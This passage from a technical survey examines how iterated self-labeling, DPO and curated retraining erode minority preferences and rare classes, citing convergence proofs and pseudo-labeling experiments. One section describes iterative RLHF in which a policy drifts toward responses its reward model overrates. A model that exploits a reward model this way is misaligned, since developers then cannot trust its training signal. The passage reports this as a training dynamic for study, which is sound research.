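The prior may be much stronger than in this example. Christian and colleagues needed a minimum of roughly 100,000 labels to offset a base model's values. If the prior counted as much as that many labels, the first model would give the long answer 10.4%, and the later rounds would have almost nothing left to erase. Counting a pretrained tendency in labels is only a rough analogy, but it suggests that a strong prior replaces a small minority's judgment during the first training run.

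Each assumption behind the convergence result can fail:

- **Every learner starts from the same prior.** This fits reinitialization, where each round starts from the original model. He and colleagues continue training from the previous round's model instead. Continuing isn't necessarily safer, since Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that DPO reliably amplified planted traits only when training continued from the previous model.
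- **Learners pick hypotheses at random.** If they always choose the most probable one, the two-language example ends with 95% of learners speaking the language that the prior favored at 60%. Any prior between 50% and 95% gives the same result, so a slight tendency can matter as much as a strong one. Ordinary training is probably closer to this case, because it searches for the best fit.
- **The data can change a learner's mind.** If the two languages never agree and speakers never make errors, every learner adopts the first learner's language. Iterated learning can therefore produce complete path dependence as well as convergence to the prior. Hard labels with no human data come close to this in the necklace example, because once every label favors the short answer, no label can change the next model's choice.

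Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the version in which the learner picks the most probable hypothesis to language models. They prove that after enough rounds the learner becomes certain of one hypothesis. That hypothesis is a peak of the prior or, if the outputs are filtered, a peak among the hypotheses the filter allows.

In one experiment, a language model read 20 acronyms and wrote 20 more, then repeated this using its own latest acronyms as examples. Language models tend to favor common words. When 4 to 10 of the original acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to between 93% and 98%. When only 2 were, it reached 44%. The share grew from every starting point, but the starting point still mattered when the experiment ended. This is a fairly indirect test of retraining because the model read the examples in its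 prompt and its weights never changed.

Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B with repeated DPO on its own responses, using another language model as a judge to choose the more helpful ones. The responses became much longer than those of a model trained with standard RLHF. Instructing the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. Length is the most common reason for disagreement in the human data, so this result is relevant to the necklace minority. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the growth came from the trained model's own tendency to write longer responses and how much from the judge's preference for them.

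Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested more directly whether the seed stops mattering. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten rounds of training on generated text, restarting from the base model each time. One chain began with ordinary text and another with artificially regular text. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The regular text began at 0.52, but after ten rounds the two chains had reached 0.33 and 0.31. This is what convergence to a prior would look like, but sentence structure is weak evidence about preferences. Guo and colleagues also describe the link to iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

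### What the 2026 guarantees for self-rewarding training cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that dependence on the initial model decays exponentially as a model trains on its own judgments. The theorem does not address whether the influence of chance features in a small seed set also fades with more rounds.

In Fu and colleagues' setup, the model writes two responses to each prompt and scores each by its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A DPO-style update then shifts probability toward the higher-scoring response. No human preference enters after the start, and Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference."

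The quantity whose influence decays, κ₀, is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the initial model's most likely response. If p is 70% on every prompt, κ₀ is 1.43, and if p is 1%, κ₀ is 100. So κ₀ measures how spread out the model's choices are, but not which response the model favors.

If one initial model gives the short necklace answer a probability of 70% and another gives the long answer 70%, they have the same κ₀. The ideal update raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. The leading response always stays in the lead. When β is 1, its probability rises from 70% to 84%, 97% and 99.9% over three rounds. The first model ends up almost always giving the short answer and the second the long one, so the final answer depends entirely on the initial model.

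The theorem also requires β to shrink as the number of comparisons grows. With 10,000 comparisons per round, β would be around 0.01, and a single ideal round would make the model nearly certain.

This near-certainty is how the theorem defines success. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favorite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

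1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where n is the number of comparisons per round and T the number of rounds. The second term in the brackets shrinks as T grows, and this is the exponential decay. On a question of taste, meeting the guarantee means erasing the minority.

Even as a result about confidence, the decay could at most halve the limit, however many rounds are run. The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, including the start. So κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, and it still depends on the initial model through c.

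Long responses make c extremely small. If a model gave each word of its favorite response a 90% probability, a 53-word response would have a probability of 0.4%, and a 356-word response about 5 in 100 quadrillion. When c is that small, the second term barely shrinks from round to round, and the limit is far above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is also weak when opinions are close. The constant γ is the smallest gap, across all prompts, between the log-probabilities of the favorite response and the runner-up. A 70 to 30 split gives a gap of 0.85, but a 51 to 49 split gives 0.04, which makes the limit about 21 times looser. A near tie on one prompt therefore loosens the limit for all of them.

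The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal update exactly. This is least plausible for rare prompts, where a network relies most on what it learned from other data. Fu and colleagues derive their guarantees for a simple linear model and say that extending them to transformers, the networks behind current language models, is still an open problem.

Their score is based on a response's log-probability, which falls with every extra word, so with real responses it would tend to favor the short necklace answer whatever people wanted. The proof avoids this by assuming that all responses have the same length. Kim and colleagues instead score a response by how much its probability has risen since before the seed training, which lets the human labels influence which response wins. The theorem doesn't cover that method or He and colleagues', which uses the labeled comparisons again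 in every round.

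## Theory: what repeated selection of outputs does to a minority preference

A policy that labels its own responses can only select from responses it generates. Even if its labels perfectly reflect a 60 to 40 split in preferences, training on them changes how often it generates each kind of answer, and the answers the minority prefers can become too rare to be labeled.

### Preference collapse

Standard training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses and penalizes it for moving away from the reference model. The penalty's strength is β, the setting that also appears in DPO. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that for a pair of responses, a penalty of strength 1 leads to

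trained probability ∝ reference probability × reward model's preference

Suppose the reference model writes the short necklace answer 90% of the time and the long one 10%, and the reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer the short one. Multiplying each answer's frequency by the share of people who prefer it gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the short answer and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the long one. The trained policy therefore writes the short answer 93% of the time (0.54 / 0.58) and the long one 7%, although 40% of people prefer the long one.

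The same formula can work against a majority. If the reference model wrote the long answer 90% of the time, the trained policy would still write it 86% of the time. The policy matches people's preferences only if the reference model was evenly split.

If the reference model writes the long answer only 1% of the time, training reduces this to 0.67%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 raises the 1.5 to 1 odds in favor of the short answer to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the long answer falls to 0.0175%. About 84% of batches of 1,000 responses would then contain no long answer. With no penalty, the best policy for a 51 to 49 preference is to always write the majority's answer.

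Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. In the formula, an answer disappears completely only if the reference model gives it zero probability. But when they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

That measurement probably overstates the danger to a *kind* of answer. Any single 356-word text is far less probable than a 53-word one, but there are far more possible 356-word texts, so a model can give each a tiny probability and still write long answers half the time. The total probability of all long answers is what matters to the minority.

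Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which in theory makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice, the small model OPT-1.3B wrote gibberish when trained this way. They fixed this by giving the bonus only to responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely and keeping the old penalty for the rest. The mismatch between policy and reward model was then 41% smaller than with standard training for OPT-1.3B and 29% smaller for Llama-2-7B. However, the old penalty still applies to answers that the reference model rarely writes, which may be the ones that most need protection.

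It is also debatable whether a policy should match the split. If it can't tell who is asking, always giving the short answer suits 60% of people, while giving each answer in proportion to its support suits only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But matching sometimes gives people in the minority the answer they want, and they can ask again when it doesn't. In a self-labeling loop, matching also provides examples of both answers, which later rounds need.

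### Selecting and retraining in rounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a simple form of curation in which a model produces K outputs, somebody picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The image generator Midjourney produces such data. It shows four images per prompt, users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images.

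Picks follow the Bradley-Terry rule extended to K outputs, so an output with score r wins with probability e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all K. If the next model learns the distribution of picks exactly, then

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the average of K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over K − 1 other random outputs). An output with H = 2 becomes twice as common in one round. H can't exceed K, so small pools limit how fast the model changes. In a very large pool, H(x) is e^r(x) divided by the current average of e^r.

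After t rounds with large pools, each output's probability is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x)). Standard training with penalty β makes it proportional to p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of selection have the same effect as one full optimization with β = 1/t. Running ten rounds, for example, is equivalent to weakening the penalty to 0.1.

With a 60 to 40 preference for the short answer, the odds in its favor grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. A model that starts with an even split reaches 98.3% to 1.7% after ten rounds. Selecting from only two candidates at a time is slower and leaves the long answer with 11% after ten rounds. A 51 to 49 preference takes about 100 rounds to shift the split as far as a 60 to 40 preference does in ten, so close disagreements can easily survive a short run.

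These figures assume that the picks split 60 to 40. A self-labeler that uses hard labels picks the short answer from every mixed pair, so a long answer is selected only when both candidates are long. The share of long answers is squared in each round, falling from 50% to 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of e^r / largest possible e^r

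The average score can't rise forever, so the variance of the scores has to shrink to zero, leaving only outputs with the same score. These outputs can still differ in other ways. In this theoretical model, a majority's preference wins if the first model gives its answer any probability. But if two kinds of answer tie for the best score, their ratio stays the same as in the first model, however many rounds follow.

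Selection can also shift a group's share even when the score doesn't refer to the group. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In one run, they scored images by a classifier's confidence in its guess, whatever the guess was. The classes' shares still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Confidence thresholds for pseudo-labels carry the same risk.

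### Mixing in reference data

The outcome changes if every round also includes some reference data, which can be real data or outputs of the first model. With λ selected outputs for every reference example, the update becomes

p_(t+1)(x) = 1/(1 + λ) × p_ref(x) + λ/(1 + λ) × p_t(x) × H(x)

The first term guarantees each kind of answer a minimum share in every round. With the same 60 to 40 preference, large pools, and reference data split evenly between the two answers, making half of the training data reference data keeps the long answer at 41% instead of letting it disappear. The long answer settles at about 5% if there are 29 selected outputs for every reference example, which is the ratio of pseudo-labels to seed labels in Kim and colleagues' setup.

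Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference data, but only when λ is below 1/(K − 1). This means that reference data must make up more than half of the mix with two candidates per pick, and more than three quarters with four. In the classifier-confidence experiment, they tested a mix with two thirds real images. The class shares stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then leveled off.

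Reference data protects only what it contains. The first model's outputs preserve that model's habits, including any habit of never writing long answers. Winning responses from a majority-vote seed set leave out the long necklace answer.

### Selecting with two rewards instead of one

A model that uses a single score for everyone can barely represent disagreement. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random noise to the score to represent both a person's inconsistency and differences in taste between people. A model like this treats the fourth necklace annotator as someone who shares the majority's preference but happened to deviate from it.

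Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, give each side its own reward function. For every pick, they use the first reward with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. With large pools,

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × [q × e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x)/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂. Dividing by these averages is what protects the minority. As long answers become rare, Z₁ falls, so each remaining long answer gets a bigger boost whenever the minority's reward makes the pick.

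How well this works depends on leakage, the extent to which one side's reward also favors the other side's best answers. If people who prefer the long answer would choose it over the short one by 10 to 1, the minority's leakage, κ₁, is 0.1. The majority's leakage, κ₂, is defined in the same way. (The full definition adds an allowance for answers that are only nearly the best.) If the share of long answers settles down, it lies between

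(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

With q = 0.3 and both leakages at 0.1, the long answer ends up with 22% to 33% of the output. If there are only two kinds of answer and everyone on the same side gives the same scores, the update can be solved exactly, and the long answer's share is 26%. As leakage approaches zero, this share approaches 30%.

The lower bound reaches zero when κ₁ equals q. When long answers are very rare, a pick made using the minority's reward is at least about 1/κ₁ times as likely to be a long answer as a random pick would be. A fraction q of picks use that reward, so the share of long answers grows by a factor of at least about q/κ₁ per round. At κ₁ = q this minimum factor is 1, so growth is no longer guaranteed.

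The minority may still survive at that point, because the majority's reward also sometimes picks a long answer. In the two-answer case with equal leakages, a 30% minority dies out only when leakage passes 0.43, meaning each side picks its own favorite less than 70% of the time. More generally, a minority of size q survives if both sides choose their favorites more than 1 − q of the time. A 10% minority therefore needs people to be more than 90% consistent. People may not be that consistent, given that 17% of the paired PluriHarms ratings were far apart.

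### Small pools and compromise answers

Pool size matters even more for self-labeling, because many methods compare only two responses. Suppose both sides are perfectly consistent, so there is no leakage. If a kind of answer is rare, the chance that a pool of K candidates contains it is about K times its share. The minority's reward then selects it in a fraction q of those cases, so its share grows only if q × K is greater than 1.

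| Candidates per pick | Final share of long answers when q = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 10 | 29% |
| Very many | 30% |

With two candidates, using separate rewards makes no difference. In a mixed pair, the long answer wins 30% of the time whether the winner is chosen by a random person or by a single pooled score, so its share falls every round. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Falahati and colleagues, who prove their results for very large pools and show that the error for smaller ones shrinks roughly with the square root of K. But the theorem doesn't protect a minority preference in a loop like Kim and colleagues', where the policy writes two responses per prompt.

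The theory also assumes that no compromise answer does well with both sides. Suppose the policy sometimes writes a 150-word necklace answer, and people on each side prefer their own favorite to it by only 5 to 3. With q = 0.3, large pools and no other leakage, the compromise ends up with 75% of the output and the short answer with 25%. The long answer, which the minority prefers, disappears, although the minority may not mind much. Falahati and colleagues saw the same kind of merging in simulations with two preferred points on a plane when the points were close together.

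They also describe the ideal outcome as a bargain. The weighted Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes

(first side's gain)^q × (second side's gain)^(1 − q)

where each side's gain is measured from what it would get if the model wrote only the other side's favorite. If a fraction α of the output goes to the first side, this product is proportional to α^q × (1 − α)^(1 − q), which is largest at α = q. The result makes proportional output look fair, but the developer chooses q. If the developer sets q at 0.1 for a group that makes up 30% of users, the loop reaches the bargaining solution for 0.1.

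### How the theory compares with experiments

Falahati and colleagues tested unequal preferences on the CIFAR-10 image generator. One reward favored one class of image and the other favored a second class. In each of 25 rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. They measured the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class, 0.69 if the images are split evenly between two classes, and 2.30 if they are split evenly among ten.

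| q | Entropy if the two classes split exactly q to 1 − q | Entropy measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.113 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.791 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.098 |

At q = 0.5, entropy was higher than two classes can produce, so images from other classes must have survived too. At q = 0.3, entropy was 0.036, so almost no diversity was left. If only the two favored classes remained, the rarer one would have had about 0.6% of the images instead of 30%.

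Falahati and colleagues describe this as partial collapse toward the dominant preference, but don't explain why it happened at a value of q where their theory predicts survival. Leakage probably isn't the cause, because an image the classifier recognizes as one class gets almost no reward for the other. Small pools would fit better, because with three candidates per pick, the rarer class should die out at q = 0.3 and survive at 0.4, which is where the measured entropy jumps. But Falahati and colleagues kept one image in 20, which suggests pools of about 20, and pools of that size should preserve the 30% share almost completely.

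Imperfect retraining could also contribute, since the image network in Gilestro's experiments overproduced its most common outputs. The effect would have to be strong, because with pools of 20 a nearly extinct class should grow about sixfold per round. Some of the variation is probably noise, because entropy was higher at q = 0.2 than at 0.3.

The other experiments don't settle the matter. In the simulations on a plane, the final shares followed q closely, and a preference with a weight of 10% ended up with 9.0% to 9.5% of the output. But some of these simulations only ran the theory's own update. In others, the fitted model had exactly two components from the tenth round on, one for each preference.

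The experiments closest to language model training all gave the preferences equal weight:

- **Learned image rewards.** Three reward models trained to predict which images people like took turns making the picks. Image quality declined least when all three took part. When the reward for attractiveness was left out, the variety in attractiveness shrank about as much as it did with a single reward, so the method only protects preferences that somebody includes.
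- **Text length.** A small GPT-2 model trained for 20 rounds with two target lengths. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths stayed. This is close to the necklace dispute, but a wide spread of lengths doesn't show that answers clustered around both targets.
- **Helpfulness and safety.** Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, trained for 30 rounds on its own selected responses. Alternating between a helpfulness reward and a safety reward kept both scores competitive, while using either one alone made the other worse. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct with both rewards, compared with 47% to 49% with one.

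The Qwen experiment is the most realistic, but it uses preferences for helpfulness and safety, which a single response can satisfy together, unlike preferences for 53 and 356 words. It also splits the preferences equally, which gives little evidence about minorities. The only trained generator that Falahati and colleagues tested with unequal weights lost the smaller side at q = 0.3.

### Rewards that are pooled or keep changing

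In the models so far, the rewards are known and fixed, and Falahati and colleagues' model also keeps each group's reward separate. A typical self-labeler instead fits one reward to everybody's votes, then updates that reward, or the policy that contains it, on its own output.

Pooling people's votes into a single reward can by itself reverse the result. Suppose 30% of people always prefer the long answer and 70% always prefer the short one. If each group has its own reward and outputs are selected from large pools, long answers that start at 30% of outputs stay at 30%. A single Bradley-Terry score fitted to the same votes multiplies the odds in favor of the short answer by 2.3 each round, and the long answer's share drops below 1% in five rounds. To keep the rewards separate, a developer would need to know which votes came from which group, but a dataset of majority labels doesn't record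 this.

A different problem arises when the reward model keeps learning from the policy's responses. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this loop. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those responses can reinforce the error. The ordinary policy update does not account for this because it treats the reward model as fixed. The paper adds a penalty for responses that would shift the reward model in the policy's favor, and reports better-aligned responses from Llama-3.2-1B.

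In their small-scale tests, the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. One example of such a model is one that gives a single score for two groups with opposite tastes, though they didn't test that case. Their loop also collects new feedback on the policy's responses, which self-labeling doesn't do. So under self-labeling, once the policy stops writing long necklace answers, the new data can't correct a score that is too low for them.

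### When preferences move toward the outputs

People's preferences can change as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, an October 2026 paper, model users who gradually come to like what they see. A list of numbers, w, describes how much users value each feature of an output, and after every round

new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × average features of the model's outputs

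Here β is the speed at which preferences change, not the penalty. Selection and retraining work as in Ferbach and colleagues' model.

If the training data contains only selected outputs, the model can end up producing only one output, which could be any of them, and users' preferences will have shifted to match it. When preferences are fixed, the best-liked output eventually wins, but when they shift, an output can become the best-liked because it was common early on. Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over if it starts far enough ahead. If the outputs have no features in common, the proof applies only when the leading one already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces and users already strongly favor it.

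Wei and colleagues' experiments began with much smaller shares. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users preferred cats, the output moved toward cats instead. However, users' preferences changed by only 1% per round, so fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result. When preferences changed by 30% per round, the takeover was slower because users first moved toward the varied images that the model was still producing.

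Enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point. When real images made up 90% of the training data, the ten classes stayed close to equal in both the airplane run and the cat run. At the experiment's settings, however, the theorem for this case guarantees a single outcome only if selected outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data.

Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce the amount needed. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four classes at 8% or more while users preferred airplanes. When half of the data was real images drawn evenly from all ten classes, the four classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third was real images, but nearly all of those came from the four classes, the four classes ended at 8.4% to 11.3%. As with adding rare prompts to a seed set, the developer has to know in advance what needs protection.

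A self-labeling loop may change the model's preferences rather than people's. Kim and colleagues' policy gives higher scores to responses whose probability has risen since before the seed training, so each round of training can raise its scores for the kinds of response it was just trained to produce. People's preferences affect training again if the developer later collects a new seed set from the model's users. By then, those users may have come to prefer short answers, and their votes wouldn't show that an earlier minority had wanted long ones.

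Wei and colleagues use a single w for all users, so their analysis covers rare outputs but not minority groups of users. They sketch a version in which each group has its own preferences and all groups use the same model, but leave open whether the groups would converge.

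## Experiments on classification with rare classes and weak groups

In theory, self-labeling can preserve or erase a rare judgment, depending partly on how often the model's labels are wrong and for whom. Researchers can rarely measure this with preference data, but they can with classification data, where each example has a correct label, such as "truck" for a photo of a truck. They take a fully labeled dataset, hide most of the labels, let a model fill them in, and count its mistakes for each class or group. The basic findings date from 2021. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that pseudo-labels favor common classes, but suggest that the early remedies are less reliable than they seemed.

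### Groups that start out weaker usually gain less

Self-labeling usually raises average accuracy. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how evenly the gains are spread. They define a group's benefit ratio as

(accuracy after self-labeling − accuracy from seed labels alone) / (accuracy if people label everything − accuracy from seed labels alone)

Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of a group's examples after training on the seed set, 58% after self-labeling, and 87% if people label all the data. Self-labeling lowers accuracy for this group by 2 points, while human labels for all the data would raise it by 27, so the ratio is −2/27, or about −7%.

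The gap between two groups can shrink even when the stronger group has the higher ratio. If self-labeling takes a strong group from 90% to 94% when 95% was possible, and a weak group from 50% to 70% when 90% was possible, the strong group's ratio is 80% and the weak group's is 50%. The gap between them still shrinks from 40 points to 24.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error after self-labeling. They assume that one model trains on the seed set and labels the rest of the data once, and that a second model then trains on everything. With probability 1 − δ,

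error ≤ η + s + √(2 log(4/δ) / N)

Here η is the share of wrong labels in the expanded data, which equals the first model's error rate times the fraction of the data that is pseudo-labeled. s measures how uncertain the pseudo-labels are, and is zero for hard labels. N is the number of examples, so the last term shrinks as the data grows.

When every example has one correct label, training on the N_L human labels alone has the limit √(2 log(4/δ) / N_L). Comparing the two limits suggests that self-labeling with hard labels harms a group when

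η > √(2 log(4/δ) / N_L) − √(2 log(4/δ) / N)

With 200 human labels and 5,800 pseudo-labels for the group, and δ at 5%, the right side is 17%. If more than 17% of the group's labels are wrong, the formula predicts that the harm from the wrong labels outweighs the benefit of the extra data.

The 17% figure compares two worst-case limits, not two error rates, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The proof also relies on an inequality for a classifier chosen in advance, whereas the trained classifier is fitted to the data. The role of η is easier to trust, because a model that closely fits its pseudo-labels also reproduces most of their errors.

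In the main experiments, all groups had the same number of labeled examples and the same number of unlabeled examples, so no group was rare. On CIFAR-10, with 25 to 50 labels for each of the ten image classes, the classes with higher initial accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios. The same was true for ten topics from Yahoo! Answers, with 100 to 200 labels each. Zhu and colleagues also trained a network on only the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a related image dataset, and measured its accuracy on the 100 narrower classes within them. Some of those classes had negative benefit ratios.

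Random error in the initial accuracies can't easily explain this pattern. A class that scored too high at the start by luck would seem to gain less afterward, which is the opposite of the result.

Losses in accuracy were less common than small gains. With 250 labels spread evenly over the CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on dogs stayed low, and with 185 labels spread unevenly, it fell. With 150 uneven labels, one self-labeling method lowered accuracy for two classes and another lowered it for four. In most other cases, strong classes gained more, but weak ones didn't lose accuracy.

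### Toxic comments

The most socially relevant test used Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people have labeled toxic or not. Zhu and colleagues sorted comments that mention Asian, Black, Latin or white people into eight groups, based on which of these people they mention and whether they were labeled toxic.

| Data | Human labels | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest | Groups with a negative ratio | Standard deviation across groups |
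|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 400 | −13.8% | 29.5% | 3 | 19.28 |
| Labeled comments balanced | 400 | −11.3% | 33.9% | 2 | 17.29 |
| All comments balanced | 400 | −7.4% | 40.6% | 1 | 15.29 |
| All comments balanced, more labels | 800 | 3.9% | 25.0% | 0 | 7.64 |

In the appendix, the 7.64 is for 1,200 labels, and the figure for 800 is 11.69. Either way, more human labels made the benefits more equal. Balancing all the comments is impractical because the developer would need to know which unlabeled comments are toxic. Balancing only the labeled ones is feasible, but it reduced the standard deviation by just 2 points.

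Group size doesn't explain which groups lost in the unbalanced data. The largest group, 3,254 toxic comments that mention white people, had a ratio of −9.6%, while the smallest, 282 toxic comments that mention Latin people, had one of 28.2%.

The signs suggest a different explanation. For comments that mention Black or Latin people, accuracy rose on the toxic ones and fell on the harmless ones. For comments that mention white people, it fell on the toxic ones and rose on the harmless ones. This is what would happen if self-labeling made the model quicker to call a comment toxic when it mentions Black or Latin people, and slower when it mentions white people. (This reading assumes that full human labeling would have helped every group.)

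The benefit ratios for individual groups are noisy. Testing used a tenth of the data, or about 142 comments per group in the balanced version, which gives each group's accuracy a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The average benefit ratio was only 12% to 15%, so noise could have changed the sign for some groups.

Pseudo-labeling sometimes helps weak classes the most. Islam, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution*, sorted apps into harmless ones and four kinds of unwanted software. The F1 score they used runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With about 400 labels, pseudo-labeling raised one classifier's score from 12.5 to 26.3 for adware, its weakest class, but only from 62.8 to 63.6 for harmless apps.

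This classifier was examined closely because its overall gain was the largest, so it may not be typical. With about 80 labels, pseudo-labeling lowered the accuracy of another classifier, a random forest, by 3.1 points. Adware also had much more room to improve than harmless apps, so it could have gained the most points and still had the lower benefit ratio.

Adding human labels for a weak group helps less if the pseudo-labels outweigh them. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) warns that inaccurate pseudo-labels can lead to a model "effectively ignoring the informative trusted labels from the minority group."

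### Rare classes get few pseudo-labels, but fairly accurate ones

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) found a way to exploit a more specific problem that rarity causes. They removed images from CIFAR-10 until the most common class had 5,000 training images and the rarest had 50. They kept labels for only a tenth of the images, about 500 in the most common class and 5 in the rarest. They then trained a model with FixMatch, a standard method that keeps confident pseudo-labels and trains the model to give the same label to a distorted copy of each image.

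The model's *recall*, the share of a class's images that it recognizes, was 98.5% for the most common class and 8.4% for the rarest. Its *precision* for the rarest class, the share of images assigned to that class that belong there, was 97.7%. It found 84 of the rarest class's 1,000 test images and wrongly assigned only about 2 images from other classes to it.

A model trained on a hundred times as many examples of one class as of another will assign an unclear image to the common class. It predicts the rare class only when the evidence is strong, so it misses most of the rare images, but its rare-class predictions are usually correct.

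The 97.7% probably overstates how accurate the rare pseudo-labels are, because the test set has the same number of images in every class. In the unlabeled data, only about 45 of 11,000 images belong to the rarest class. At the same error rates, the model would correctly label about 4 of the 45 and wrongly assign 2 or 3 images from other classes to the rarest class, so precision would be around 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on two test errors, but the overstatement grows as a class gets rarer.

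In each round, CReST adds to the human labels every pseudo-label for the rarest class but only the most confident ones for common classes. With L classes ordered from most to least common, and N_k human labels for class k, the fraction it keeps for class l is

(N_(L+1−l) / N_1)^α

So the number of labels for the rarest class determines what fraction of its pseudo-labels the most common class keeps. With a 100-to-1 imbalance and α = 1/3, it keeps 22% of them.

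With α set to 0, the method kept every pseudo-label, as ordinary self-training does, and accuracy didn't improve over the rounds. Setting α to 1 eventually reversed the bias. After the tenth round, recall for the rarest class rose from 55% to 71%, but it dropped sharply for seven of the other nine classes.

A second version, CReST+, adds *distribution alignment*, which adjusts the model's probabilities so that its average predictions match the proportions in the human labels:

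new probability ∝ old probability × (class's share of human labels / class's share of the model's predictions)

Suppose a class makes up 10% of the human labels but only 5% of the model's predictions. If the model gives an image a 40% probability of belonging to that class and 60% of belonging elsewhere, alignment raises the 40% to 58%, and the pseudo-label switches to the rare class.

CReST+ also makes the target proportions more equal each round. If the human labels have a 100-to-1 imbalance, it aims for 10 to 1 by the last round. Starting with such a strong correction would add too many wrong rare-class labels.

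| Recall on test images | FixMatch | With CReST | With CReST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 98.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Fourth most common | 83.5% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Second rarest | 8.9% | 47.0% | 60.3% |
| Rarest | 7.2% | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| Average of all ten | 64.9% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

All three models had the same human labels, so five labels were enough to recognize most images of the rarest class, and FixMatch by itself used them poorly. But these results come from one split of the data, at the level of class imbalance that Wei, Sohn and colleagues used to choose their settings. Across all their CIFAR tests, CReST+ raised average accuracy by 3.0 to 11.8 points.

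### What has held up

*Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) still finds that FixMatch predicts the largest class too often and rare classes too seldom. CReST+ reduced this bias without removing it. It lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points when the imbalance was 10 or 20 to 1, and raised it by about 2 points at 50 or 100 to 1. The tests with greater imbalance also had a larger share of labeled data, so it isn't clear which caused the gain.

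CReST adds less when the underlying method already corrects for class frequency. In *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025) report one such comparison in which CReST lowered accuracy by 2 points and another in which it raised accuracy by 2. They argue that many methods confuse rare classes with difficult ones. This fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues that some classes fall behind even when all are the same size.

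Pretrained models make a larger difference. *ULFine* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from CLIP, a model already trained on captioned images. In a test much like the one in the table, accuracy was 67.8% with FixMatch trained from scratch and 93.2% after light training of CLIP. However, the paper reports only limited gains for rare classes. It also finds that the lightly trained model makes fewer wrong pseudo-labels but is more confident in them, so a confidence threshold removes fewer of its errors.

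The overall average of 93.2% suggests that the rare classes gained a lot. Three of the ten classes had 20 labels or fewer. If the test set had equal numbers of each class, as is usual, those three must have averaged at least 77%. In the table's FixMatch column, the three rarest classes averaged 25%. CLIP's training data probably included many captioned pictures of these everyday objects, so they were rare only in the new labels. A language model might similarly need few examples of a rare criterion if its earlier training already covered that criterion well.

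### When rebalancing fails

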